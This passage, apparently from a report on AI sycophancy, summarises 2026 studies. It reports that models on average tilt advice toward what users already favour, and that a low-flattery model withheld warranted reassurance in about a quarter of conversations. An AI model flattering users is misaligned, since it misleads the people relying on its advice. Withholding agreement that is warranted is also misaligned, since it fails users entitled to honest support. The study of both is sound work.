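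Subtler sycophancy is still widespread. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) asked 102 models from 17 companies for advice and counted the points for and against what the user was considering. On average, every model gave more supporting points than opposing ones, and this imbalance showed no trend over time. Some of it may be justified, since many of the things people consider doing are sensible.

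That survey tested the models through the interfaces that programmers use. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares answers from those interfaces with answers from the chat products. The difference it reports means that survey scores may not describe what ordinary users see.

A model with a low sycophancy score can also be too reluctant to reassure or agree with users. In *FIGS*, Grok 4.6 flattered users least, but even with the ordinary prompt it failed 26.4% of the conversations that called for reassurance or agreement, compared with 1.8% for Claude Fable 5.1.
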